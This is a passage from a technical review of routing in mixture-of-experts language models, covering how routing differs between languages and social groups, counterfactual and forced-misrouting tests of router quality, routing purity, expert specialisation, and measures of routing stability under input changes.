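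Two samples of the same language also differ a little, and because the divergence can't be negative, chance alone pushes it above zero. A permutation test estimates by how much. Each shuffle swaps the two group labels within each pair of matched texts with a probability of one half, then recomputes the divergence. The test repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If b out of B shuffles give a divergence at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). The test has to swap labels for whole texts because neighbouring tokens are not independent. In a model with dozens of layers, at least one will probably look significant by chance, so it is safer to compare the largest divergence over all layers with the largest one in each shuffle.

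This test will nearly always find a significant difference between languages, since the router receives different tokens. The size of the divergence is then more informative than the p-value, but it needs a baseline. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026) split each language's text at random into two halves and compared the halves as if they were different languages. The divergence between English texts on two different topics would be another useful baseline.

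Published divergences are hard to compare because papers average at different stages. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared each passage with its English translation and then averaged the divergences. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues, 2026) first averaged the routing over all documents in a language and then computed one divergence per pair of languages. Averaging first can only lower the plain divergence, because differences between passages cancel. Both papers averaged the router's probabilities rather than counting selections. Averaging probabilities is less noisy, but it includes experts that the router didn't select, and in a model with a selection offset it would leave out the offset's effect.

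Bandarkar and colleagues also adjust for entropy. Routing becomes more concentrated with depth, which by itself raises the plain divergence, so they divide it by an upper limit that depends on the two entropies:

$$D = \frac{\text{JSD}(p, q)}{\log E - \frac{1}{2}\left(H(p) + H(q)\right)}$$

The adjusted divergence makes layers easier to compare, but it is misleading when both groups have almost even loads. For example, if one group sends 13% of its assignments to each of experts 1 to 4 and 12% to each of experts 5 to 8, and another group does the reverse, the plain divergence is only about 0.001 bits, but the adjusted one is 1, its maximum. Reporting both versions avoids such false alarms.

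### Languages share experts mainly in the middle layers

Bandarkar and colleagues ran four open models on FLORES-200 passages in English and 12 other languages. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE and OLMoE, a small, mostly English model from the Allen Institute for AI. In Qwen3, routing for every other language diverged most from English in the first and last layers and least in the middle ones. A plausible explanation is that the early layers process a language's script and words, the middle layers process the meaning that translations share, and the late layers produce words in the language.

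The pattern has exceptions. In OLMoE, only languages that the model handles reasonably well, such as French and Chinese, clearly followed the pattern. Phi-3.5-MoE had very low divergence in its first layer because it sent all languages to the same few experts. Low divergence can therefore come from poor load balancing as well as sensible sharing, so it should always be interpreted together with the entropy.

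Models also tended to understand a language less well when its routing in the middle layers diverged more from that of English. Bandarkar and colleagues compared this divergence with accuracy on Belebele, a reading test based on the same FLORES passages. The correlation was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers, but only −0.40 to −0.60 in GPT-OSS. With 12 languages, a correlation of −0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 0.1, so the GPT-OSS result is weak evidence on its own. Even the strong correlations don't show that routing causes the differences in scores, because a language with little training data would probably have both unusual routing and low scores.

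Bandarkar and colleagues tested for a causal effect by changing the routing. They found experts that a model used much more often for English mathematics problems than for general English text, then raised these experts' router scores in the middle layers while the model solved mathematics problems in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in GPT-OSS. On medical questions in 13 languages, the gains were 0.7 to 1.0 points. English mathematics scores fell slightly in all three models, so the change did not make the models better at mathematics in general.

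The gains were uneven. Scores rose by 9.6 points for Swahili in GPT-OSS but fell by 4.4 for Thai in Qwen3. Bandarkar and colleagues tuned which experts to change, and how strongly, for each model and task, and extending the change slightly beyond the middle layers turned the gains into losses. The averages may therefore somewhat overstate the benefit.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), however, found a similar effect in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* when they steered the middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B towards experts associated with English. The average score over six languages on a mathematics test rose from 80.8% to 82.7%, mostly because Swahili rose from 52.8% to 60.0%. Japanese and German did not change. Together, the two studies make it likely that some of the gap between languages comes from routing in the middle layers, though they closed only a small part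 of it.

### Less common languages use fewer experts

Divergence shows that two groups use different experts, but not which group uses a narrower set. Khandelwal and colleagues found that non-English text had markedly lower group-level entropy than English in OLMoE's middle and later layers. In the final layer, routing for the other languages was very different from routing for English but similar across those languages, which shared a small set of experts.

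Bandarkar and colleagues found that the router's probabilities for a single token became more concentrated in deeper layers, and that this happened faster in other languages than in English. Tokens from the same sentence also shared more experts in other languages, especially those with the least training data. The likely cause is that load balancing during training acted mostly on English text, which spread English over many experts and left few for other languages.

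Bar Joseph and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, between Hebrew and English. They ran the base versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano on about 1,300 matched passages, mostly from TED talks. Through most of Qwen3, normalised entropy was between 0.71 and 0.79 for both languages. In the last layers it dropped sharply for Hebrew, whose tokens went to a narrow set of experts, while English tokens stayed more spread out. Nemotron's gap between the languages was also largest in its last layers. This pattern is better described as concentration than as "routing collapse", their term for it, because it affected one language in a few layers.

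They then continued training both models on a mixture of 60% Hebrew and 40% English. Afterwards, Hebrew was spread more evenly across experts than English in most layers of both models. The concentration at the end disappeared in Nemotron and shrank in Qwen3. In Nemotron, the cosine similarity between the two languages' expert use, averaged over layers, rose from 0.82 to 0.96, where 1 means identical proportions.

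Another of their results needs more caution. They classified an expert as shared if its average router probabilities for the two languages, a and b, satisfied |a − b|/(a + b) ≤ 0.1. By this measure, the number of shared experts rose from 56 to 87 out of 128 in Qwen3 and from 94 to 127 in Nemotron. But they averaged the index over layers for each expert number, which combines unrelated experts. Opposite preferences cancel, so experts look more neutral than they are. The direction of the change is credible because the layer-by-layer similarity agrees with it, but the totals are not counts of individual experts.

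It is unclear whether the broader routing improved Hebrew performance. Nemotron's average over six Hebrew tests rose from 65.6 to 68.0, but almost all of that gain came from an Israeli trivia test, where its score rose from 58.1 to 72.1. More training on Hebrew text would teach a model such facts regardless of its routing. Qwen3's average rose by less than a point, and its trivia score fell.

Japanese showed the same concentration in the last layers of Qwen3. A version with continued training on Japanese text largely lost it, while a version only fine-tuned on example answers kept it. The fine-tuned version improved on some tests but dropped 9.3 points on mathematics, and Bar Joseph and colleagues attribute this unevenness to the remaining concentration. Their Hebrew data contradict that explanation, because fine-tuning alone removed the concentration in Nemotron and the results were just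 as uneven, with a gain of 12 points on mathematics and a loss of 18 on a common-sense test.

### Different routing can be necessary

Chen and colleagues came close to testing whether making routing more similar across languages helps in every layer, as it should if different routing always meant worse performance. They switched off the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B used predominantly for one language, separately in early, middle and late layers. They then measured the model's accuracy on mathematics problems in that language and checked whether it answered in the right language.

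| Layers with experts switched off | Swahili accuracy (%) | Bengali accuracy (%) | French accuracy (%) | French problems answered in French (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 88.0 |
| Early | 6.8 | 53.6 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| Middle | 48.0 | 84.0 | 86.4 | 88.4 |
| Late | 20.4 | 72.4 | 88.0 | 3.6 |

When the experts specific to a problem's language were switched off in the early layers, the model misread Swahili and Bengali problems. When they were switched off in the late layers, it still solved the French problems but almost never wrote its answers in French. Switching off other languages' experts had little effect, so the damage came from losing the language's own experts. Switching off language-specific experts in the middle layers also had a small effect, but this result is less conclusive because those layers had fewer of them to switch off.

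Counting experts exclusive to one language is not a good measure of fairness either. Chen and colleagues found the most in English and Chinese, which dominate the training data, but they also found more in Swahili and Bengali than in languages such as German and French, which had very few. The count also depends on which languages are compared. An expert that serves German, French and Spanish equally would look exclusive to German if the other two were left out.

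Separate experts can improve performance on a rare language when the model trains with them from the start. In *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases*, Tarun, Meister and Bosselut (2026) trained models on a mixture in which Swahili made up 0.85% of the tokens. They chose a set of preferred experts for each language and added 0.03 to those experts' selection scores for tokens in that language. Swahili's set was about four times as large as a set proportional to its share of the data. The router could still choose other experts, and the additions were no longer needed after training.

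Swahili prediction error fell slightly, and by less in larger models (0.55% at 345 million parameters, 0.40% at 3 billion and 0.30% at 10.6 billion), while English error barely changed. But the routes had become functionally more separate. Switching off Swahili's four preferred experts raised its prediction error by 107%, while switching off the four it used most in an ordinary model raised it by 9%.

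Separating languages more strictly did not always improve results. In a mixture of eight languages, Tarun and colleagues compared their method with two stricter ones. Using fixed groups of experts for each language barely changed the average error of the seven smaller languages, improving Khmer by 4.1% but making Chinese 2.0% worse. Adding a training objective that pushed the languages' routing distributions apart raised the average error by 1.0%. Greater routing divergence can therefore accompany better or worse results, depending on how the experts were trained and how much languages can still share them.

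### Prompts about social groups

The evidence on social groups is thinner and mostly concerns how models write about people rather than how well they serve them. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models*, compared neutral prompts such as "The doctor said that" with versions that mentioned a gender, race, religion or nationality. All five models they tested routed the two kinds of prompt differently. The median divergence ranged from 0.013 in Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, to 0.090 in Qwen3, which has 128.

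They then tested whether the experts that reacted most to these words were responsible for stereotypes. They lowered the router's probabilities for those experts in one to three layers per model and measured the effect on CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, so 50% means no overall preference. OLMoE's score fell from 68.4% to 67.8%, and the largest change in any model was 1.3 points. The search found no setting that helped DeepSeekMoE. Random reweighting had effects of similar size, and four tests of generated text showed no consistent change.

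In OLMoE and Qwen3, the intervention changed at least one of the selected experts for more than 99% of tokens in the affected layers. But in OLMoE, about five of the eight experts typically stayed the same, and only about 5% of the router's probability moved away from the experts it had originally selected. Lee and colleagues also tried higher strengths and switched off up to 30 of the most sensitive experts across all layers, but the preference still moved by no more than 1.3 points. An expert can evidently react to the word "female" without storing a stereotype about women.

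The researchers used some of the same sentence pairs to select the layers and to evaluate the result. This overlap would normally make an intervention look better than it is, so it doesn't explain the small effect. The result covers only English and this type of reweighting.

In work on face analysis, "routing-induced bias" refers to a router sending demographic groups to different experts because some groups are rare in the training data. In *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization*, Hwang (2026) trained a model with four experts to predict whether annotators had labelled a celebrity's photo as attractive. The average accuracy gap between men and women with the same true label was 13.3 points. Giving rare combinations of label and sex more weight in training cut the gap to 4.2 points, and adding a term that spread each photo over more experts lowered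 it only slightly further, to 4.1.

The imbalance in the data therefore explains most of the gap, and routing may explain very little. The same network without experts had a gap of 27.8 points, twice as large. Hwang's model also runs all four experts on every photo and mixes their outputs, so its results don't apply directly to a router that selects only a few.

### Confounds and quality gaps

A difference in routing between two groups may come more from the text used to represent them than from the groups themselves. When comparing languages, the hardest problem to avoid is tokenisation. Khandelwal and colleagues continued training OLMoE on 35 billion tokens in seven languages and compared routing in its final layers. Languages that shared more tokens were routed more similarly (a rank correlation of −0.56 between vocabulary overlap and routing divergence), and vocabulary overlap predicted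 routing better than language family did. Hindi and Marathi, which share about 90% of their tokens, were routed much alike, while English and Dutch, which belong to the same family but share only about 9%, were routed differently. An apparent response to language in the late layers may therefore partly be a response to particular tokens.

Bandarkar and colleagues found that English texts on mathematics and medicine diverged from general English mainly in the middle layers, where routing is most similar across languages. If the English sample consists of technical manuals and the Swahili sample of news, the difference in topic will therefore raise the middle-layer divergence, which is the divergence most closely related to task scores. Using translations of the same texts prevents this, although translations may not resemble what speakers of the language actually write.

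Text length is a problem even with short prompts. In the study by Lee and colleagues, adding a demographic word made prompts 1.2 to 1.7 tokens longer on average, and one of the demographic templates had no neutral counterpart. Some of the divergence they measured may come from these differences. Comparing "female" with "male", or with an unrelated adjective such as "tall", would be a fairer test than comparing it with no adjective. Translations cannot be matched on both content and token count. It is usually better to match the content, report the token counts, and check whether the result holds for passages of similar length.

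A routing gap between groups should always be reported with the quality gap between the same groups, ideally measured on the same texts. The simplest measure of quality is accuracy on a translated test. Prediction error per token is misleading across languages because some need many more tokens for the same sentence, so it is better to compare the total error over a matched passage. Small tests can miss real quality gaps. With 250 questions per language, as in the mathematics test that Bandarkar and colleagues used, each accuracy score has a standard error of up to about three percentage points.

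If quality is equal across groups, a routing gap needs no repair. If quality differs but routing doesn't, the cause is something other than routing, such as experts trained on too little text in the affected language. If both differ, scarce training data may have caused each gap independently. To test whether routing contributes to the quality gap, researchers can change the routing for the affected group and check whether quality improves more than it does after a random change of the same size.

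## Testing whether the router chooses useful experts

The best evidence that routing harms some languages came from changing the routes and checking whether quality improved. The same approach can test a router on any text, but it is hard to find something to compare the router's choices with.

### Why there is no correct route to compare with

A router that selects eight of 128 experts chooses from about 1.4 trillion possible sets for each token in each layer. The model runs only the chosen set, so its output doesn't show whether another set would have worked better.

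Training doesn't supply the missing comparison either, as Yoon, Wang and colleagues show in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026). Let C be the prediction error on the next token, y the layer's output, and $g_j$ expert j's mixing weight, normalised over the selected set S. A small change in expert j's router score then affects the error by

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} g_j \, \nabla_y C \cdot \left(F_j(x) - y\right) & \text{if } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

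The gradient of the loss with respect to an expert's router score shows whether giving that expert more weight would reduce the error, but only if the expert ran. For an expert that did not run, the gradient is zero if the model normalises over only the selected experts. Otherwise, the expert's score still affects the loss through the softmax, but that effect doesn't depend on what the expert would have produced. Balancing methods use only counts and probabilities, so they can send more tokens to an idle expert but can't identify the tokens it would handle well. Training tries different experts on similar tokens, but it never compares two routes on the same token.

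The best route also depends on how the experts were trained. Counterfactual routes and forced misrouting can show how well a router uses its existing experts, while a reference router can show whether dividing the work differently would have produced better experts.

### Counterfactual routes

A counterfactual route is a set of k experts that the router did not choose, tried on the same token to see what they would have produced. Yoon and colleagues tested such routes on 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The model under test wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept one with a correct final answer.

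They changed the route of one token in one layer at a time. To generate each alternative route, they added random noise to the scores of the router's 32 highest-scoring experts and selected the top k. They repeated this to get 32 routes. With this type of noise, each draw is equivalent to picking k experts one after another using the router's probabilities, so the alternatives usually include some of the router's top-ranked experts. For each route, they recomputed the mixing weights, ran the rest of the model and recorded the probability of the token that came next in the solution.

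They then sorted the tokens into three bins by the average of this probability over the 32 alternatives. The results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B were:

| | Confident (above 90%) | Ambiguous (50–90%) | Fragile (50% or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens (%) | 78.7 | 14.3 | 6.9 |
| Standard route is the best of 33 (%) | 51.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Standard route is in the best five (%) | 68.8 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
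| Standard route is in the best ten (%) | 80.5 | 26.5 | 36.7 |
| Probability with standard route (%) | 99.6 | 77.9 | 40.2 |
| Probability with best route (%) | 99.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 |
| Gap (percentage points) | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20.4 |

The 51.9% figure means little, even though it is far higher than 0.8%. On confident tokens, nearly every route gives the next token a probability close to 100%, so the ranking of routes depends on tiny differences.

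If the standard route were ranked at random among the 33 routes, it would be the best on 3.0% of fragile tokens, in the best five on 15.2% and in the best ten on 30.3%. It was actually the best less often than that, but in the best ten more often. This would be surprising if the router systematically chose badly. It fits a route that performs about as well as its alternatives on average but rarely does exceptionally well. Yoon and colleagues also found that the standard route's probability stayed close to the average over the alternatives. On these tokens, the router in this layer therefore did about as well as noisy versions of itself.

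The gap of 20.4 points overstates the problem because it compares one route with the best of 33. If the probabilities from different routes varied around a common average with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 33 would exceed that average by about 21 points, even if there were no fault in the router. A fairer baseline is how far a randomly picked alternative falls short of the best route.

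Picking the best route also relies on hindsight, because the router chooses before the next token is known. Suppose a sentence could continue equally well with "so" or "thus". The standard route gives each word 50%, while some other routes give 60% to "so" and others give 60% to "thus". Whichever word the solution contains, the routes that favour it look better, and the standard route appears to fall 10 points short even though the router made no mistake.

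The objection is stronger because the model wrote the solutions itself. When a model samples a token from its own probabilities, no other probabilities can give that token a higher log-probability on average unless they are chosen after seeing it. This doesn't apply exactly here, because keeping only correct solutions favours tokens that helped, and better routes might make those tokens more likely. But a router could probably never capture much of the measured gap. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the token was a lucky sample. A more direct test would continue each solution many times from the standard route and from an alternative, and compare how often each route leads to the right answer.

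The gap on fragile tokens was smaller in Qwen3's first layer (11.4 points) and a middle layer (12.8), where later layers can still compensate for a poor route. On three harder tests, the last layer's gap was 19 to 21 points. Among the other models, the gap was 11.8 points for GPT-OSS-20B, 20.8 for OLMoE and 24.9 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Yoon and colleagues see the same pattern in all four models, but the routers differ more than the gaps suggest. OLMoE's standard route was in the best ten on 59.0% of fragile tokens, nearly twice the chance rate. On ambiguous tokens, it gave the next token a probability of 95.3%, while the alternatives averaged 90% at most. OLMoE's router clearly chooses better than noisy versions of itself, although its gap on fragile tokens is slightly larger than Qwen3's. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's standard route was in the best ten on 26.2% of fragile tokens, below chance. Ranks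 should therefore always be reported with the gap. Comparisons between models also need care because the 32 candidate experts were all the experts in a GPT-OSS layer but only a quarter of those in a Qwen3 layer.

The test requires little enough compute to run routinely. It took two hours on two workstation graphics cards for Qwen3 and less than 20 minutes on one card for each of the smaller models.

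### Retraining only the router

If the router is at fault, retraining it alone should help. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the parameters, in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. They used about 2,200 correct solutions per model and trained only on tokens to which the model gave a probability below about 90%. For each of these tokens, they sampled alternative routes and picked the one with the lowest error. If it had a lower error than the current route, training raised the scores of experts found only in the better route and lowered the scores of those found only in the current one. After training, the model routed tokens as usual, with no extra search.

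They then tested both models on 90 competition problems, with 160 attempts at each, and estimated the chance that at least one of K attempts would be correct. The retrained models did slightly better at most values of K, and the 95% intervals did not overlap at some of them. These intervals reflect the randomness of the attempts but not the choice of only 90 problems. They also compared the retrained routers only with the originals, not with routers trained on the same solutions in the ordinary way, so some of the gain may come from extra training on mathematics. Yoon and colleagues claim only that better routing can correct some errors without changing the experts, and the result does suggest this.

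The retrained router also shows that the gap is a poor measure of progress. When Yoon and colleagues applied it to the original model's solutions, its route was the best on 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%, but the average probability of the next token fell from 37.5% to 35.0% and the gap widened from 19.2 to 21.9 points. A slight change in which tokens counted as fragile may explain part of this. On confident tokens, the router's route was the best less often (27.0%, down from 42.7%), but the probability barely changed, which confirms that ranks mean little there.

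### A reference router and routing purity

Falke and colleagues compared learned routers with a reference router that reserved four experts for each of eight languages. The reference router outperformed every learned router they tested. Their model has a single mixture-of-experts layer with 32 experts and selects four per token. The languages mostly use different scripts, and each makes up an eighth of the data.

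A small classifier, trained to predict the language from the token alone, was used to decide which tokens belong clearly to one language. An earlier version also used neighbouring tokens and identified the language of almost every token, including digits, so it could not separate language-specific tokens from general ones.

Routing purity measures how far each expert concentrates on one domain, here a language. If expert i receives $n_i$ language-specific tokens, of which $n_{i,d}$ come from domain d, then

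$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E} \max_d \frac{n_{i,d}}{n_i}$$

An expert that receives 900 Thai tokens and 100 Hindi tokens scores 0.9, and one that receives equal numbers of tokens from all eight languages scores 0.125. Falke and colleagues give the minimum score as 1/E, but it is 1/D for D equally common domains, because the most common domain can't have less than an average share of the expert's tokens. The minimum in their set-up is therefore 0.125 rather than 0.03.

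Purity doesn't show whether an expert handles its language well, or whether a token went to the right one of its language's four experts. It also gives a nearly idle expert as much weight as a busy one. An expert that receives only three tokens, all Thai, scores a perfect 1. Purity should therefore accompany utilisation, which falls when experts are idle.

The measure only works when the domains are known and about equally common. If 90% of the text is English, a router that picks experts at random will give every expert about 90% English, and purity will be 0.9 without any specialisation. Ordinary web text is also a problem because its domains overlap and usually have no labels.

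Falke and colleagues trained 98 configurations of the model, varying the balancing method, its strength and the number of sequences it balanced over. A score combining purity and utilisation predicted quality well; its rank correlation with prediction error was −0.80. They then trained the same 98 configurations on Dolma3, a public collection of ordinary training text. The scores from the language data had a correlation of only −0.28 with prediction error on Dolma3.

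They attribute the weaker correlation to noise in the prediction error of small models, which would make the testbed more informative than ordinary validation. The correlation may also be weaker because dividing work among experts in a way that suits eight separate languages matters less for ordinary text. Results from their larger models on Dolma3 support the advice to balance over more sequences, but they did not test whether purity predicts quality there. The testbed is therefore better for comparing training methods than for judging a finished model.

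### The conflict between balance and specialisation

Across the 98 configurations, the conflict between balance and specialisation depended strongly on how many sequences the balancing loss covered at once. When it covered only one, weakening the loss raised purity and lowered utilisation almost linearly. When it covered more, the same model could score well on both. The choice of balancing method mattered much less. The pattern also held when the number of languages differed from the number of experts.

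*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, offers an explanation for the effect of scope. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of a part μ that all tokens in the batch share and a part of its own. If μ raised one expert's score more than the others', it would do so for every token and overload that expert. A balancing loss therefore pushes the router towards scores that don't depend on μ. In a batch of legal text, μ includes whatever marks the text as legal, so the router learns not to use the information it would need to send legal text to experts that specialise in it.

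They proved this for a simplified loss and small router scores. The router in GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained with a balancing loss, did suppress the shared direction in deeper layers. They did not see this in two models balanced with a selection offset, but at least one of those also used a different optimiser, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

Falke and colleagues argue that the two purposes of balancing need different amounts of it. Each expert needs only enough tokens over the whole of training to avoid sitting idle, but the processors need equal work at every step to avoid waiting for one another. Balancing over many sequences keeps the experts in use and leaves room for them to specialise, but individual steps can still be uneven. Falke and colleagues say that it also preserves speed, but their utilisation figures cover the whole batch and so cannot show this.

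Capacity limits make the conflict harder to avoid. When Falke and colleagues imposed strict limits, models predicted best with strong balancing over few sequences, because weaker balancing caused too many dropped tokens. The strong balancing lowered purity. With looser limits, the models that predicted best had both high purity and high utilisation.

Perfect utilisation isn't always the right target either. When the experts were split into more, smaller ones, the best model had lower utilisation. In deeper models, purity was low in the first mixture-of-experts layer under every setting and high in the last, so a single target for all layers would be misleading.

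### Forced misrouting

Forced misrouting sends tokens to worse experts and measures how much the model's performance drops. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) replaced each token's selected experts with those in the middle of the router's ranking. In a model with 746 million parameters, the average prediction error rose from 3.187 to 7.249, which means the probability the model typically gave the correct next token fell from about 4% to 0.07%.

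A loss this large shows that the router's ranking contains a lot of information. This is compatible with the finding that some routers do no better than their noisy versions on hard tokens, because a router can separate suitable experts from unsuitable ones without ranking the suitable ones correctly. But the two results come from different models, and the size of the loss also depends on how many layers the test reroutes, which Teng and colleagues don't specify.

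They used the test to evaluate a training method that gives more weight to errors from experts whose tokens have high prediction error. With this method, forced misrouting raised the error from 3.182 to 7.071. That increase of 3.889 is only 4.3% smaller than the increase of 4.062 without the method, so misrouting still severely damages the model. The method's benchmark gains are more persuasive. In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, it raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 66.3% to 67.7%.

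Teng and colleagues describe the middle-ranked experts as plausible but not optimal, which is hard to accept given the size of the damage. Real routing errors are more likely to replace the lowest-ranked selected expert with the next one in the ranking. A more useful test would start with that swap, move gradually down the ranking, and plot the added error at each step, with randomly chosen experts as a baseline.

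A small added error could mean that every expert is competent enough to stand in for another, or that the experts are near-duplicates and the model is wasting capacity. Teng and colleagues therefore also checked specialisation, and found that the link between experts and types of text became slightly stronger.

Prediction error per expert is also an unreliable measure of competence because it depends on which tokens the expert receives. In the ordinary model, the experts with the least traffic had lower error (3.072) than those with the most (3.176), but they may have received easier tokens. To compare competence, a test has to give different experts the same tokens.

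### What experts specialise in

Purity is based on the idea that experts specialise in recognisable domains. Researchers disagree about whether they do so in ordinary models, and the answer affects what good routing should look like.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that specialisation comes from how the model represents text, not from the router. A router computes its scores with a linear formula, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. They confirmed this in five models. They also found that tokens with quite different vectors sometimes get similar scores, so similar routing doesn't prove that the model represents two tokens similarly.

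To test whether routing follows content, researchers ran solutions that 60 language models had written for 30 competition mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the busiest experts, which together handled 80% of the assignments. The lists for two solutions to the same problem by different writers had a Jaccard overlap of about 60%, the same as the lists for solutions to different problems by one writer. The writer therefore affected routing about as much as the problem did. But all the texts were competition mathematics, so some experts could still specialize in mathematics as a whole. In a separate comparison of mathematics and general web text, pairs of texts from different datasets had less similar vectors than pairs from the same dataset and tended to use different experts.

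They also found that prompts can be a poor guide to which experts matter. In GPT-OSS-20B, keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised prediction error on prompts by less than 10%, but did much more damage on the model's answers. Tests of whether experts are useful should therefore include generated text.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) proposes that each expert handles many small, unrelated features. One expert, for example, responded to both C preprocessor directives and spices. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a token's vector into a few recognisable features. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. They then grouped all the features into about 50 topics. If an expert covered a single domain, its 20 features would share one topic. Instead, each expert's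 features covered an average of 11.3 topics in a late layer of GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in OLMoE's last layer.

Random features would cover about 16.6 topics if all topics were equally common, so the experts are somewhat coherent. They may be less coherent than this comparison suggests, because random features would cover fewer topics if some topics were much more common than others. On the other hand, Lasy and colleagues assigned each feature to at most one expert, which could split a domain that several experts share.

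*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), by Herbst, Wermter and Lee, presents experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They gave a language model the 20 passages in which an expert contributed most to the output and asked it to describe the expert's role. Another language model then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the expert, as half of them did. For most experts, the predictions scored above 0.8 on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

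That score is less impressive given that answering "yes" every time would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues tested the same method with 15 positive and 85 negative passages per expert and stricter rules for a match. It scored 0.38 on GPT-OSS-20B and 0.31 on OLMoE, where always answering "yes" would score 0.26. Their own descriptions, which combined up to 45 features per expert, scored 0.49 and 0.60. The difference is probably because Herbst and colleagues selected passages in which the expert was most active, and a short label can fit those passages but miss most of what the expert does.

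Herbst and colleagues also wrote new prompts to match the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the predicted word. OLMoE runs only eight of the 64 experts in each layer, so this mainly shows that the router selected the expert. Random selection would include it only 12.5% of the time, so the descriptions clearly help to predict routing. The control result adds little because the experts did not run in 80% of cases on prompts written for other experts, while random selection would leave them out 87.5% of the time.

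Direct evidence that experts have distinct functions comes from much smaller models. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models of about 80 million parameters with 1,024 tiny experts per layer. Blocking one expert associated with time reduced the probability of time-related words by 34% on relevant prompts, and blocking one associated with places reduced the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking the experts associated with numbers and linking words had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Only about 15% of the experts had a single clear subject, even though each expert's output was always a multiple of one fixed vector.

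These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. An expert can perform several precise functions that have no common subject, and the router can send it the relevant tokens because the model represents them in similar ways. The evidence is mainly against the idea that each expert covers only one broad subject. Languages are a partial exception, since switching off a language's own experts in early or late layers seriously damaged performance, although those experts may also have other functions.

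Low purity by subject in an ordinary model therefore does not indicate poor routing. There is also probably no single ideal division of labour. Ternovtsii and Bilak report from a companion study that five quite different routing designs reached practically the same prediction quality, even though individual experts had distinct effects. Different routers can train different sets of experts that work equally well, so a route is good or bad only in relation to the experts that trained with it.

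## Measuring how far routing changes when the input changes

Nobody knows the correct route for a token, but some changes to a prompt clearly shouldn't matter, such as a stray space at the end. If a change like that sends many tokens to different experts, the routing is unstable, whichever route was better. Testing for this requires running the model with and without the change and comparing the routing logs.

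### Rerunning and comparing

The tester picks a change that should leave the answer the same, runs the model on the original and the changed input, and compares the selected experts token by token in each layer. The simplest change is to add a little Gaussian noise to the vectors inside the model, because the tokens still line up exactly.

If the change is an edit to the text, only the tokens after the edit should count. In a model that reads from left to right, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so routes before the edit can't respond to it. Including them would make the router look more stable than it is. Running the original input twice also helps, because some routes may change without any edit. Rounding errors can differ between runs, and capacity limits can drop different assignments when the rest of the batch changes.

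Top-1 agreement, also called top-1 stability, is the share of tokens whose highest-scoring expert is the same in both runs. It ignores the other k − 1 experts, and it counts a swap between first and second place as a change even though the same experts run. Jaccard overlap compares the whole sets A and B. If the change replaces q of the k experts, the two sets share k − q experts and contain k + q between them:

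$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{k-q}{k+q}$$

Replacing one expert gives a Jaccard overlap of 7/9 = 0.78 when k = 8, but only 1/3 = 0.33 when k = 2. Scores from models with different k are not directly comparable, so it helps to also report the average number of replaced experts. That number can't be recovered from the average overlap. With k = 8, an average overlap of 0.65 is consistent with anywhere from 1.7 to 2.8 replaced experts per token, depending on how unevenly the replacements are spread across tokens.

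A collapsed router picks the same experts whatever the input, so it gets a perfect score on both measures. The overlap between randomly paired, unrelated tokens in the same layer is a useful baseline for detecting this. An overlap of 0.95 after a harmless change is good if unrelated tokens overlap by 0.10, but it is almost no evidence of stable routing if they overlap by 0.94.

### The routing margin

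How easily a route changes depends on how close the decision was. The routing margin is the score gap between the last expert selected and the first one rejected. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest,

$$\Delta = z_{(k)} - z_{(k+1)}$$

Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that if every selected expert outscores every rejected one by at least Δ, the selected set cannot change while every score error is smaller than Δ/2. Errors that small can shrink the gap between two experts by less than Δ, so a rejected expert cannot overtake a selected one.

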